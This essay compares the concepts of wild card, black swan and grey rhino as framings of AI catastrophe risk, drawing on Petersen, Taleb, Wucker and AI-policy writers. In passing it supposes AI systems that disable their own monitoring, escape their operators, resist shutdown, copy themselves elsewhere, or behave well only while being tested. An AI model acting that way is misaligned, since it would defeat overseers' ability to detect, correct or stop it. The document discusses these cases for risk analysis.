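# Black swans, wild cards and grey rhinos as framings of AI catastrophe risk

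## Three terms for surprise, and Petersen's wild cards

"Wild card", "black swan" and "grey rhino" are popular names for large events that catch institutions unprepared. They come from futures studies, finance and public policy. People who write about artificial intelligence have adopted them to describe AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction.

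John Petersen, an American futurist at the Arlington Institute, uses "wild card" for a low-probability, high-impact event that arrives too fast for institutions to adapt. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb calls an event a black swan if it is outside regular expectations, has extreme impact, and seems explainable only afterwards. The policy analyst Michele Wucker's grey rhino is a highly probable, high-impact danger that people can see but neglect.

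The terms differ in whether anyone could have foreseen the event and whether people thought it likely. Futurists can describe a wild card in advance, but they think it improbable. A grey rhino is both in plain view and likely. A black swan surprises people who had not thought of it and so had not assigned it a probability. Risk analysts similarly distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is an event of a recognised kind whose timing or form is uncertain, such as the next large earthquake in California. An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody has thought of.

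The labels matter because they lead to different preparations. An organisation can rehearse for a known unknown, but it can only prepare for an unknown unknown by keeping reserves and limiting its overall exposure. Better foresight adds little against a grey rhino, since the people in charge already know about the danger.

### What Petersen means by a wild card

The term "wild card" is older than Petersen's use of it. In 1992 the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future in the United States wrote a joint study for business readers. The German futurist Karlheinz Steinmüller (2008), in *Thinking about the Future*, quotes their definition of a wild card as a future development or event with a relatively low probability and "a likely high impact on the conduct of business". Forecasters at the time relied heavily on trends,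 and futurists welcomed the idea as a corrective.

Petersen extended the idea of wild cards from firms to whole societies in *Out of the Blue*. The Arlington Institute published the first edition in 1997. Shaping Tomorrow, a foresight website, lists that edition with the subtitle "Wild cards and other big future surprises". Madison Books published another edition around the start of 2000 as *How to Anticipate Big Future Surprises*.

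In KurzweilAI's *Wild Cards* (2001), a text adapted from the book, Petersen gives these events four characteristics:

- They are global in scope and directly affect the human condition.
- They can disrupt, for good or ill.
- They lie beyond the control of any single institution, group or individual.
- They move rapidly.

Petersen distinguishes wild cards from other surprises mainly by their speed. He excludes the entry of large numbers of women into the workforce in the 1950s, which surprised people and greatly affected families and economies, because it happened gradually enough for society to adapt. He also excludes the world wars, because at least the aggressor saw them coming. The 1929 stock-market crash and the Depression that followed do qualify, and Petersen thought they were probably the last wild card of the century. A nuclear war would also have qualified.

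A sudden event can have causes that build up slowly. Petersen illustrates this with a pile of sand that changes shape gradually as grains land on it, until one more grain makes it collapse. On this account, societies can absorb pressure for years without visible change and then reorganise abruptly.

Petersen adds three rules for dealing with wild cards. The first is to think about them before they happen, because doing so afterwards has no value. The second is to gather and understand information, to spot early warnings and work out a response. The third is that extraordinary events require extraordinary approaches, because political, economic and military influence will often be inadequate. Petersen recommends approaches ranging from systems thinking to intuition and "even dreamwork".

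In his chapter in *Thinking about the Future*, Petersen reconciles the first rule with his view that prediction is futile. Weather, economies and crowds have too many interacting parts for anyone to forecast them far ahead, but people also fail to consider options they have never pictured. He therefore recommends building as broad a range of plausible futures as possible, so that the real one is probably among them, and then watching for signs of which one is arriving.

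Futurists call such indications weak signals, meaning early, incomplete signs that a large change may be coming. In the literature survey *Wild Cards*, Silva (2013) credits the management theorist Igor Ansoff with developing the idea in the 1970s and early 1980s. Steinmüller divides a wild card's life into three stages and places weak signals in the first, latency. During this stage the event develops out of sight, and perhaps a small group discusses it while politicians and the public do not take it seriously. In the second stage the event erupts, and people ask why nobody was prepared. In the third, normalisation, the shocks spread, people get used to the new situation and a standard explanation becomes accepted.

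Weak signals are much easier to find for someone who already has the wild card in mind. Silva quotes the foresight scholar Pierre Rossel as saying that postulating a wild card makes it natural to imagine its signals, whereas a supposed signal without a scenario behind it leads nowhere in particular. If a test model switches off its own monitoring, for example, an engineer who has thought about loss of control will read that as a warning, while one who hasn't may file it as a bug.

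### How Petersen scores the impact

*Out of the Blue* contains 84 possibilities, according to Hieronimus, in *Possibilities*, an article built on an interview with Petersen. To rank them Petersen devised the Arlington Impact Index. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018), in *Surprising Scenarios*, give its seven factors, to which experts can assign numbers by judgement:

- Timing: whether the event lies in the near, medium or far future.
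- Reach: local, regional, national or global.
- Vulnerability: how exposed the affected people or systems are.
- Certainty of outcome: how clearly anyone can tell what would follow. Less certainty means a higher impact.
- Opposition: whether people would resist the outcome or support it.
- Rate of change: whether the effects unfold over days, months, years or decades.
- Power: how close the change strikes to "an individual's essential being".

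Petersen worked through part of one case for Hieronimus, a large comet striking the Earth. It would have the greatest rate of change and the highest reach. Human vulnerability would be high, and the impact could upend civilisation, "depending on where it hit". That qualification concerns certainty of outcome and raises the comet's score under the index. Power would presumably be at the maximum too.

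Probability is not among the seven factors. The index ranks wild cards by how much they would matter if they happened, so a comet that arrives once in many millions of years can outrank a pandemic that arrives several times a century. A planner with a fixed budget also needs an estimate of probability from another source, because expected loss is usually calculated by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability.

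Because it includes a factor for rate of change, the index would also rank a slow loss of human control to AI below a fast one, even though both are lasting and have the same reach and power. In the fast case, an AI system escapes its operators and disables their means of response within a week. In the slow case, people hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time for thirty years, until they can no longer take them back.

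### Does AI catastrophe fit?

Petersen did mention AI. The KurzweilAI text includes artificial intelligence in a short list of trends and scientific endeavours that could trigger a wild card, alongside water scarcity, nanotechnology and contact with non-human intelligence. Its description of AI covers a narrowing gap between humans and machines, as computers and robots acquire more of the "attributes of sentient beings", but not loss of control or mass death. Petersen has a separate class of wild cards that are "too big to let happen" because they threaten the planet's ability to support advanced life. The examples are nuclear weapons, pollution, population growth, the manipulation of life and asteroid strikes, and do not include AI.

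Other writers of the period were more direct. Steinmüller gives "robots that become self-conscious" as an example of a technological wild card. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went much further in *Existential Risks* (2002), naming machine intelligence among the technologies that may determine whether humanity has a future.

A sudden jump in AI capability fits Petersen's description well. If a system went within days from a useful assistant to something its developers could not restrain, the effects would be global and disruptive, and no legislature or regulator could act in time. Only the condition about control is doubtful. Nobody can control a comet, but companies build AI systems deliberately and can decline to build or release them. The condition holds better for competing developers as a group, since none can stop the others, and for any system that has already escaped its operators' control.

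The slow route does not fit, because Petersen excludes changes gradual enough for society to adjust, and thirty years is long enough to pass laws and change institutions. Someone might reply that this time is no help to a society that does not use it or is losing its capacity to respond. The book's wording gives this reply some support, since the definition, as Steinmüller quotes it, covers events so large "and/or" so fast that social systems cannot respond effectively, so size alone might be enough. But the 2001 text makes rapid movement a condition, and the example of women's employment shows how Petersen applied it. A slow loss of human influence would count, at most, as the sand piling up, and the wild card would be any abrupt collapse that followed.

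The remaining condition is surprise. Petersen writes that wild cards "generally surprise everyone", but many people have publicly warned of AI catastrophe. Hauptman and Steinmüller argue that surprise is subjective, and that an event can surprise most people without surprising the experts who had envisioned it. By that standard, public warnings don't disqualify AI catastrophe as a wild card. Low probability is a harder condition to meet, because some of the people issuing the warnings think the catastrophe is quite likely.

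### Wild cards and scenarios in AI work

Steinmüller divides wild-card management into five steps. A team sets the scope of the analysis, collects a portfolio of wild cards, assesses the conditions and likely effects of each, and looks for strategies. Finally, it puts measures in place and tells the people concerned. When looking for strategies, the team first asks whether anyone can prevent the event.

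The European Commission funded a large trial of this approach. From 2008 to 2011 the iKNOW project collected more than a thousand wild cards and weak signals that might affect science and technology policy. Its team selected 60 of each for detailed description and asked experts to rate every wild card from 1 to 5 for priority and for its impact on eight domains, including the economy, security and ecosystems. Hauptman and Steinmüller report that the experts rated policy makers' preparedness as very low, often non-existent, even for wild cards they thought very important. The project did not observe how any government coped with a real event. Hauptman and Steinmüller print seven sample wild cards, none of which is about machine intelligence. They include an invisibility spray, a pathogen that destroys the algae on which the world's fuel supply depends, and a lottery whose winners enjoy a period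 of luxury and then die.

A closer parallel, built for AI, is AI Impacts' *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, an online list of developments that might come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The user gives each development a probability and presses "Generate Future", and the program draws a set of them at random. The page also describes a version in five-year steps, in which the user enters the odds for the next five years, draws a result, revises the remaining odds in light of it and draws again. Revising the odds lets one surprise make another more likely, as Petersen says wild cards do. For people who do not want to choose their own probabilities, the page provides presets, which its author calls "non-expert, hasty guesses".

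Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) reviews the ways people explore the future of AI, from novels and expert surveys to wargames that put participants in opposing roles. Avin's interest in scenario role-play led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise about the development of AI. Such exercises have one advantage over lists of wild cards for this subject. A wild card usually enters a scenario as a shock from outside, to test whether the plan survives. Much of what people fear from AI would come from choices by developers and governments reacting to one another, and in a role-play the players make those choices themselves. An exercise of this kind can show that a sequence of decisions is possible and how it feels to the people making them, but it gives very little indication of how often such a sequence would occur.

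### Confusing wild cards with black swans

Many planners use "wild card" and "black swan" interchangeably. Open Forum's *Black swan watching* (2026), first published by the Australian site The Strategist, recommends "wildcard scenarios", which it says are "also called 'black swan' or 'long tail' events". It names five shocks to plan for within the next few years: solar flares that wipe out satellite communications, near-limitless fusion power, quantum computers that break encryption, a large accident in synthetic biology, and a runaway cascade of space debris. It mentions AI only as an example of a technology that spreads quickly.

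Everything on that list is a known unknown. In a footnote, Hauptman and Steinmüller warn against confusing such events with black swans, which, as they read Taleb, are unprecedented events that have never been on anyone's mental map. Listing an event puts it on the map, so no list can contain a black swan. They allow that analysts, who cannot study true unknown unknowns, can work with "proxies", invented events that give some idea of what a real surprise might be like. An organisation that has practised on the fusion scenario may gain general flexibility and cope better with something nobody imagined, but that does not make fusion power a black swan. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, which helped to coin the term "wild card", also keeps the concepts somewhat separate. The contents list of its *Using the Future* (2025) has one chapter on wild cards and another on "the animal kingdom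 of unexpected events".

Merging the terms does the most harm when planners choose a response. Open Forum advises organisations to aim for "agility and recovery" because the causes of these shocks will be unique, hard to predict and "likely unavoidable". That is reasonable advice for an unknown unknown, where there is no particular cause to remove, but poor advice for a danger whose mechanism people can describe in advance. If researchers can say how an AI system might escape control, they can test for it, and developers can hold a system back. Planning for recovery is also no use against extinction. A planner who classes AI catastrophe as a black swan may skip the first question in Steinmüller's strategy step, which is whether the event can be prevented. The Open Forum article also suggests asking what one would regret not having done beforehand, which is a better approach but only works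 for an event one can name.

### Objections and replies

Critics and practitioners raise three main difficulties with the method, and AI sharpens each of them.

Wild cards are presented as stories, and good stories can mislead. Avin describes several pressures on fiction about AI. Writers have to entertain, which favours extremes. They also tend to give the AI a body, so audiences picture robots and overlook algorithms and networks. Critics and buyers rarely hold writers to account for misleading people about the future. More generally, each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, because two things together can never be more probable than either alone. Hauptman and Steinmüller acknowledge that too specific a forecast becomes less probable, and add that a scenario writer's imagination can introduce prejudices. They suggest that a small editorial team or the experts involved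 earlier should review each scenario. Their main defence of stories is that organisations deny unwelcome possibilities, and a believable story can overcome that denial where an abstract warning cannot. This is a fair argument for using stories to get organisations to consider a danger, but not for thinking the danger more likely after hearing one.

The list also has no natural end. Steinmüller says that one can find a wild card for every trend and that nobody can prepare for all of them, but he advises against picking only three or four, which would then get too much attention. Futurists reply that people can rank the cards by impact, watch for weak signals, and count on the exercise to make them more flexible whichever card turns up. They also argue that although each wild card is improbable, there are many of them, so the chance that at least one occurs approaches certainty over a long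 enough period. For *n* independent wild cards, each with a yearly probability *p*, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). If each of Petersen's 84 possibilities had one chance in a thousand per year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one would be about 8 per cent in a single year and 57 per cent over a decade.

The arithmetic is sound if wild cards are independent, but those that trigger one another are not. It supports keeping some general reserve, but it doesn't help in deciding how much of that reserve should go to AI, because the result is the same whichever wild cards are included.

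That decision requires probabilities, and the lists contain none that anyone has tested. Steinmüller accepts this, arguing that a rough judgement that an event is improbable but possible is enough to identify a wild card, and that objective estimates are out of reach for wild cards and scenarios alike. The Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen objects to labelling wild cards improbable, because even the future people expect may be quite unlikely. Steinmüller answers that low perceived probability and surprise go together, so neither can be dropped without the other. If perceived probability is the test, an event can count as a wild card because most people underestimate its probability, even if it is in fact likely. Another futurist, Oliver Markley, builds a typology on that possibility. According to Silva's summary, only Markley's first type has a low probability, while the other three are highly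 probable and differ in how credible people find them. An AI catastrophe that specialists think likely and the public dismisses would belong to the second type, which has high probability, high impact and low credibility.

Petersen (2009), in *How “Wild Cards” May Reshape Our Future*, compares the book with later events. Petersen writes that a few of its scenarios "no longer appear so wild": a stock-market crash, the break-up of an ice cap, virtual reality that moves information instead of people, and terrorism that swamps government defences. Petersen calls another four unrealised but still highly plausible, among them a new Chernobyl and room-temperature superconductivity. At least one scenario had plainly come close to what happened, but Petersen chose these eight from a list of 84. Because the original gave no dates or odds, there is no way to tell whether the matches reflect foresight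 or just the length of the list.

The same article lists five new wild cards: a worldwide spiritual shift, a mini ice age beginning within a few years (which has not happened), energy drawn from the vacuum, human cloning, and an official admission that aliens have visited the Earth. AI is not on the list, although Petersen had named it as a possible trigger eight years earlier. An organisation that used the 2009 list to prepare would have found nothing in it about AI.

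## Black swans: Taleb's theory and its use for AI

A list of wild cards can contain only events that somebody has thought of. Taleb is interested in the events missing from the list. In *The Black Swan* (2007) he sets three conditions for them:

- The event is an outlier, because nothing in the past "can convincingly point to its possibility".
- Its impact is extreme, whether beneficial or harmful.
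- Once it has happened, people find explanations that make it seem predictable.

The name refers to the European belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Dutch explorers saw black ones in Western Australia in 1697. Taleb's examples include the First World War, the personal computer, the break-up of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

He explains the first condition with a turkey. The farmer feeds it every day, and each meal gives it more reason to expect another, until the farmer kills it for Christmas. Suppose the turkey used Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a run of observations. After *n* safe days, the rule puts the chance that the next day is bad at 1/(*n* + 2). If the turkey is killed after 1,000 safe days, its estimate on the eve of its death is 1 in 1,002, the lowest it has ever been. The arithmetic is correct,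 but the rule assumes that every day carries the same risk, and more days of feeding could never have shown the turkey that this was false. The farmer is not surprised by the killing, and Taleb accepts that the same event can be a black swan for one observer and not for another.

### Fat tails

Past data are most misleading when outcomes have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. In a 2023 interview that Ferriss published as *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, Taleb compares weight with wealth. Adding the heaviest person alive to a group of a thousand people raises their total weight by about 0.3 per cent. If the richest person joined instead, that person would own nearly all of the group's wealth.

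Many fat-tailed quantities roughly follow a power law, in which the share of events larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*a*). If the exponent *a* is 1.16, doubling the size cuts the frequency to 2^(−1.16), or about 45 per cent, of its previous level, whatever the starting size. Disasters that kill more than two million people would be 45 per cent as common as those that kill more than one million. In a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes human height quite well, going from two standard deviations above the average to four cuts the frequency to about 0.14 per cent of its previous level, and going from four to eight cuts it to roughly two in a hundred billion. Someone who applies a bell curve to a fat-tailed danger will therefore dismiss the events that do most of the damage as impossible.

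Harm tends to be fat-tailed when it can spread. In the AI Safety Book, a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark cannot attack many people at once, but fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may burn most of the forest that is lost. Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and other co-authors give the statistical reason in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), which is that linked harms reinforce each other instead of averaging out as independent local harms do. Before the 2008 crash, two decades of calm data hid how dependent financial firms had become on one another.

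There is too little data on AI disasters to determine their distribution, so Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a toy model. A control parameter, which might represent computing power or the system's autonomy, fluctuates at random. Below a critical value, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a distant state and the loss can be enormous. Perrier concludes that the way to limit the chance of catastrophe is to limit the chance of crossing the threshold. This would be useful if researchers could identify such a parameter in a real system.

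The argument for the fat tail is weaker. In the paper's working example, the jump grows with the square root of the parameter's distance past the threshold. If the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to that distance, so its tail is only as fat as the parameter's, which Perrier has to assume.

### Resilience and ruin

Since nobody can calculate the odds of such events from experience, Taleb advises people to make themselves harder to hurt instead of trying to predict them. The hedge fund Universa, run by his former colleague Mark Spitznagel, works on this principle. It always holds options that pay off if share prices collapse, without forecasting when they will. The journalist Scott Patterson told Ferriss that the strategy can go years without making money, but that in early 2020 Universa reported a three-month return of more than 4,000 per cent on its positions.

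Insurance only helps those who survive to collect it, so it doesn't protect against ruin, a loss from which the exposed system cannot recover. To prevent ruin, Taleb and his co-authors would prohibit any action suspected of risking severe harm to the whole public unless its proposer first shows with near-certainty that it is safe. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply because ruin is permanent and its harm is effectively infinite, so any probability of ruin above zero outweighs any finite benefit.

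They also argue that small risks of ruin add up when repeated. A risk of 1 in 10,000 may look acceptable once, but if taking it once is reasonable, so is taking it again. The chance of ruin, calculated in the same way as the chance of at least one wild card, is about 10 per cent after 1,000 exposures and 63 per cent after 10,000. In AI, each release of a more powerful model might count as one exposure. The argument depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the first release carried a risk of 1 in 100 and better safety work halved the risk with each later release, the total would stay below 2 per cent however many releases followed.

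### Does AI meet the conditions?

*The Precautionary Principle* addresses harm that is global, systemic and irreversible. Its main cases are genetically modified crops and nuclear energy. It recommends severe restrictions on the crops, but mostly careful risk management for nuclear energy, because an accident at one reactor stays fairly local.

AI catastrophe is global and irreversible by definition, but whether the risk is systemic is less clear. Taleb told Ferriss that the test is whether one case makes the next more likely. If he drowns in his swimming pool, his neighbour's chance of drowning stays the same, but if he dies of COVID-19, his neighbour's chance of dying of it goes up. Thousands of organisations may build on the same AI model and inherit the same flaw, so when a chatbot gives one person bad medical advice, many others may be at risk of getting it too. A system that could copy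 itself to other computers would meet the test more directly.

The principle therefore covers the AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, but not most uses of AI. This distinction is workable for crops and reactors but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same system may draft letters and help to design a pathogen.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, describes the European Union's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law review article written before the Act was final, Kolt (2024) criticizes the drafts, arguing that they treated AI as a product safety issue and mainly protected individual consumers from immediate harm.

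### The cost of holding back

Kolt also rejects the precautionary principle as a guide for AI, arguing that it gives too little weight to what society loses by not using a technology. Intervening can do harm, just as failing to act can. Some pandemic lockdowns reduced people's access to health care, and heavy restrictions on AI could slow work on making it safer.

Taleb and his co-authors answer a similar objection, that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine. They compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and say that hunger has other remedies, such as burning less maize as fuel. This is a good answer when the benefit is finite and available by safer means. It fails if holding back could also end in ruin, because the harm is then infinite on both sides and the calculation no longer favours either.

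The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach makes that stronger objection. According to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* (2025), Bach thinks humanity is in more danger from building AI too slowly than too fast, and that AI might help people survive threats such as climate change and super-volcanoes. Delay seems to add little risk from natural disasters. *The Precautionary Principle* puts the major extinctions of the past 500 million years at intervals of millions of years. Even at one per million years, waiting a decade would add a risk of about 1 in 100,000. The risk from human-made threats such as climate change is harder to bound, and Bach's case depends mostly on those threats.

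Taleb himself compares risks when both options are dangerous. He told Ferriss that he was wary of the COVID-19 vaccines at first, but accepted them after about a billion doses had been given because the disease worried him far more. Such a comparison seems a better reply to Bach than the appeal to infinity, but it requires some estimate of each risk, which the prohibition was supposed to make unnecessary.

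Some writers propose less absolute rules. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), holds that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and criticises participants in public debate about AI for forgetting this. Kolt prefers the maximin principle, as developed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which policymakers choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody can assign probabilities. Bach's objection also applies to maximin, which gives no basis for choosing between policies if extinction is the worst case under all of them.

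### How writers on AI use the term

Some people call the arrival of AGI a black swan. On this view, its date is almost impossible to forecast because it would happen only once and breakthroughs have often surprised even the people who made them. Wilbur Wright, for example, thought powered flight was fifty years away just two years before he flew. The most extreme effects of AGI might also outweigh all the others combined, in which case a study limited to familiar harms such as job losses would miss most of its impact. But researchers have been discussing AGI under that name for years, which makes it a known unknown, and only its form and effects could still be something nobody expected.

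Kolt uses "algorithmic black swans" for high-impact risks to society from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. The examples include farming systems that cause large-scale crop failures and drug-discovery tools that someone repurposes to design chemical weapons. Such harms are hard to foresee because new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Developers also have little incentive to prevent them, since they don't bear the cost of damage spread across society. Kolt proposes five principles for regulators:

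- Anticipate large-scale harm, by monitoring what the most advanced systems can do, requiring developers to disclose audits, and protecting whistleblowers.
- Use several unrelated strategies, aimed at chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers, so that the failure of one does not bring down the rest.
- Choose methods that still work as AI spreads. Automated audits can grow with the number of systems, while human supervision of every decision cannot.
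- Experiment. A regulator could offer different groups different rewards for finding flaws, compare the results, and then plant flaws to see who notices.
- Give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis.

Using several strategies at once would help even against a danger nobody had imagined, but anticipation would not, and Kolt's own examples are all dangers somebody has described. The experiments are similarly limited, because a regulator can only plant the kinds of flaw it already knows about. For unforeseen dangers, the AI Safety Book's more modest advice is that organisations can build the capacity to respond to a rare event but cannot work out the response in detail beforehand.

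### Rare failures and formal definitions

Rare failures are a practical problem for developers even when they are not mysterious. Suppose an AI system fails dangerously once in 10 million uses. A developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If people then use the system a billion times, it will occur about 100 times. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it beforehand, the developer would need about 30 million tests, assuming the tests resemble real use. Testers who deliberately look for weaknesses may need fewer tests, but only if they know roughly where to look.

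If each failure harms one person, the result is 100 separate accidents, but a rate of 1 in 10 million is far too high if a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The turkey's case is even worse because the conditions change after the testing ends. A system that behaved well only while its developers were testing it would pass any number of tests.

Researchers in machine learning have tried to define black swans mathematically. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that a black swan can occur even in an unchanging world if people misjudge it, contrary to the usual assumption that black swans come from a changing world. Their example is the bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed within 72 hours in 2008 although, by their account, only investors' beliefs about it changed in that time.

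They model the world as a set of states, in each of which an agent chooses an action and receives a reward. One function, *u*, distorts how the agent perceives the reward *R*, and another, *w*, distorts the perceived probabilities. A combination of state and action is a black swan if it meets two requirements:

- High risk: *R* − *u*(*R*) < −*C*, where *C* is a large constant. The true outcome is much worse than the agent believes.
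- Rarity: the true probability is above zero but below some small number *ε*, while the agent treats the event as impossible.

Lee and colleagues prove that more data does not necessarily help. As observations accumulate, the agent's estimates converge on the world as it perceives it, which under certain conditions continues to differ from the real world.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a conference paper on AI safety, use a simpler definition. They measure how much worse the policy that looks best to the agent performs in the real world than the best possible policy. They call this difference the robustness gap, and a black swan occurs when it is large. This definition leaves out much of Taleb's idea, since an ordinary, frequent mistake could also cause a large gap. They also claim that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems, but they don't prove it. Their theorem shows that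 someone can construct misperceptions that lead to disaster in any setting with at least three states and two steps, but not that real developers have those misperceptions.

As a remedy, Jin and Lee borrow Taleb's notion of antifragility, which means improving under stress. They want developers to keep exposing AI systems to controlled shocks, both before and after release, so that each near-failure makes the system safer. They specify that the failures must be recoverable. Nobody can learn from ruin in this way, so the approach can help with a catastrophe only if smaller failures of the same kind come first.

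### What Taleb has said about AI

Taleb's reported remarks on AI are about financial markets. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a capable model cheaply, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17 per cent in a day, wiping out $589 billion of its market value. Fortune (2025) reported that Taleb called this "the beginning" and thought later falls could be two or three times as large.

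In February 2026 Taleb told Bloomberg that the rise in AI shares depended too heavily on a few companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. Finance News Network's *Taleb Warns of AI-Driven Market Fragility* adds that he expected bankruptcies among software companies and pointed out that later rivals often overtake early innovators.

A crash in AI shares would not be an AI catastrophe, and might even slow the development of dangerous systems. These remarks do not address extinction or loss of control, so they are not evidence of Taleb's views on either.

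### Is AI catastrophe a black swan?

Taleb applies the label "black swan" more strictly than many others do. Kolt lists COVID-19 as a black swan but notes that Taleb objects. Taleb had written about the danger of a pandemic in *The Black Swan*, and he regards COVID-19 as a white swan, a high-impact event that was certain to happen eventually. Other writers call it a grey swan, a rare, high-impact event of a kind that people can foresee, though they cannot predict its timing or details.

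By that standard, AI catastrophe is not a black swan either, at least for anyone who follows the subject. Textbook chapters and law review articles already cover it, so it is hardly outside expectations, and "grey swan" describes it better.

The comparison with COVID-19 is inexact, however, because pandemics have killed people throughout history, whereas no AI system has ever taken lasting control from humanity. Taleb's first condition is that nothing in the past points convincingly to the event, so an event can meet it even if people have predicted it. The case for AI catastrophe rests mainly on argument and on small-scale failures. Kolt notes that surveys of AI researchers consistently find concern about catastrophic harm, but that prominent figures such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun play down the risk. If the catastrophe came, it could be a black swan for those who had found the arguments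 unconvincing and a grey swan for those who had accepted them. Either way, extinction would not meet Taleb's third condition, because nobody would be left to explain it afterwards.

The particular route to catastrophe could still surprise everyone. Developers can test for the routes that researchers have described, such as engineered pathogens and systems that resist shutdown. For any other route, the best protection is to limit exposure, as Taleb advises. "Grey swan" also has the same problem as "wild card", since both terms imply that the event is improbable.

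## Grey rhinos: probable dangers that are seen and neglected

Wucker includes high probability in her definition of a "grey rhino" in Macmillan's *Meet the Gray Rhino*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book. The reviewer in Investing by the Books' *Wucker, Michele* adds that people wilfully neglect these dangers. As for the colour, black rhinos and white rhinos are both grey, and Wucker thinks people who sort them by name miss the most obvious thing about them.

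Wucker calls the grey rhino a complement to Taleb's black swan, but she dislikes the way people use his term. In a June 2016 talk at the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for international ethics, she said that people can recognise a black swan only in hindsight, so the term doesn't help them beforehand. She also complained that leaders use it as an excuse after a disaster, saying that nobody could have seen the event coming.

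Her main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, wrote in 2013 that almost every important economist and policymaker had missed it. Wucker points out that the FBI warned of widespread mortgage fraud in 2004, that the International Monetary Fund issued repeated warnings, and that Goldman Sachs bet against mortgages before the market collapsed.

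Wucker still allows some room for Taleb's idea of black swans. In an interview with Jaye (2017), *Do “Gray Rhinos” Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*, she said that several obvious dangers interacted in 2008 to create a problem much bigger than any of them, and that such a combination is very hard to predict. On this account, several grey rhinos combined to produce a black swan.

### Kinds of rhino and stages of response

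Wucker described four kinds of grey rhino to Jaye:

- A charging rhino needs a response right away.
- A recurring rhino has come before, like seasonal flu or a financial crisis, so people have some idea of what to do.
- A meta-rhino is a structural weakness that makes other dangers harder to handle. Wucker's example is a company board whose members all have similar backgrounds and so judge risks badly.
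- An unidentified rhino is a danger whose nature is still unclear.

She put AI in the last group and said the only certainty about it was that it would greatly disrupt job markets. This group fits her definition of a grey rhino poorly, because people who are unsure what a danger consists of can hardly call it obvious or highly probable.

The book also divides the response to a grey rhino into five stages:

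1. Denial: people refuse to believe in the danger or play it down.
2. Muddling: they accept that it exists but find reasons to put off dealing with it.
3. Diagnosing: they look for a solution, and often quarrel over what it should be.
4. Panic: the danger is upon them, and they act fast but not always wisely.
5. Action or a trampling, and sometimes both.

Action takes the fewest resources in the early stages, when people are least likely to act. Some societies act only after disaster strikes. The Netherlands, for example, built its major flood defences after the North Sea flood of 1953 killed nearly 2,000 people.

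### Why people neglect what they can see

Wucker got the idea from Argentina's debt crisis, which she covered as a financial journalist. In early 2001 the country's debt was rising while its economy shrank, and people on Wall Street were discussing a plan for creditors to write off about 30 per cent of the debt. Several bankers told her that everyone thought the write-off was necessary but that they would lose their jobs for saying so in public. Their banks were earning large fees from restructurings that added to the debt, and the bankers had quarterly bonuses to think about. Argentina defaulted about nine months later, and the creditors lost more than 70 per cent.

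The bankers understood the danger, but speaking up would have harmed them more than keeping quiet. Politicians with short terms face a similar choice. Suppose a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of striking in any year. It is 92 per cent likely to strike within fifty years, but a minister who ignores it for a four-year term has about a four in five chance of escaping it. Prevention would use up that minister's budget and mostly benefit later ministers.

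Neglecting a danger is also profitable when other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay would cost an AI developer $10 billion and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The delay would prevent an average of $100 billion in losses to society, ten times its cost. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so the delay would save it only $5 billion on average, half of what the delay would cost.

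Competition adds to the pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a standard problem in game theory. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down. But if its rivals slow down, it can overtake them by continuing, and if they continue, it must do the same to avoid falling behind. So they all continue, even if they would all prefer to slow down.

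Acting early can hurt even someone who turns out to be right. The investor Michael Burry began betting against subprime mortgages in 2005, two years before they started to fail. His clients complained about the wait, and he had to dismiss half his staff to keep the bet going.

Institutions can neglect a danger unintentionally because they are too slow to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

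### What people call a grey rhino in AI

Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, used the term in January 2025 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he warned that if countries were left to descend into "disorderly competition" over AI, that competition would become a grey rhino "right in front of us". He wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. He also compared developing the technology to driving on an expressway, where nobody feels safe accelerating without working brakes.

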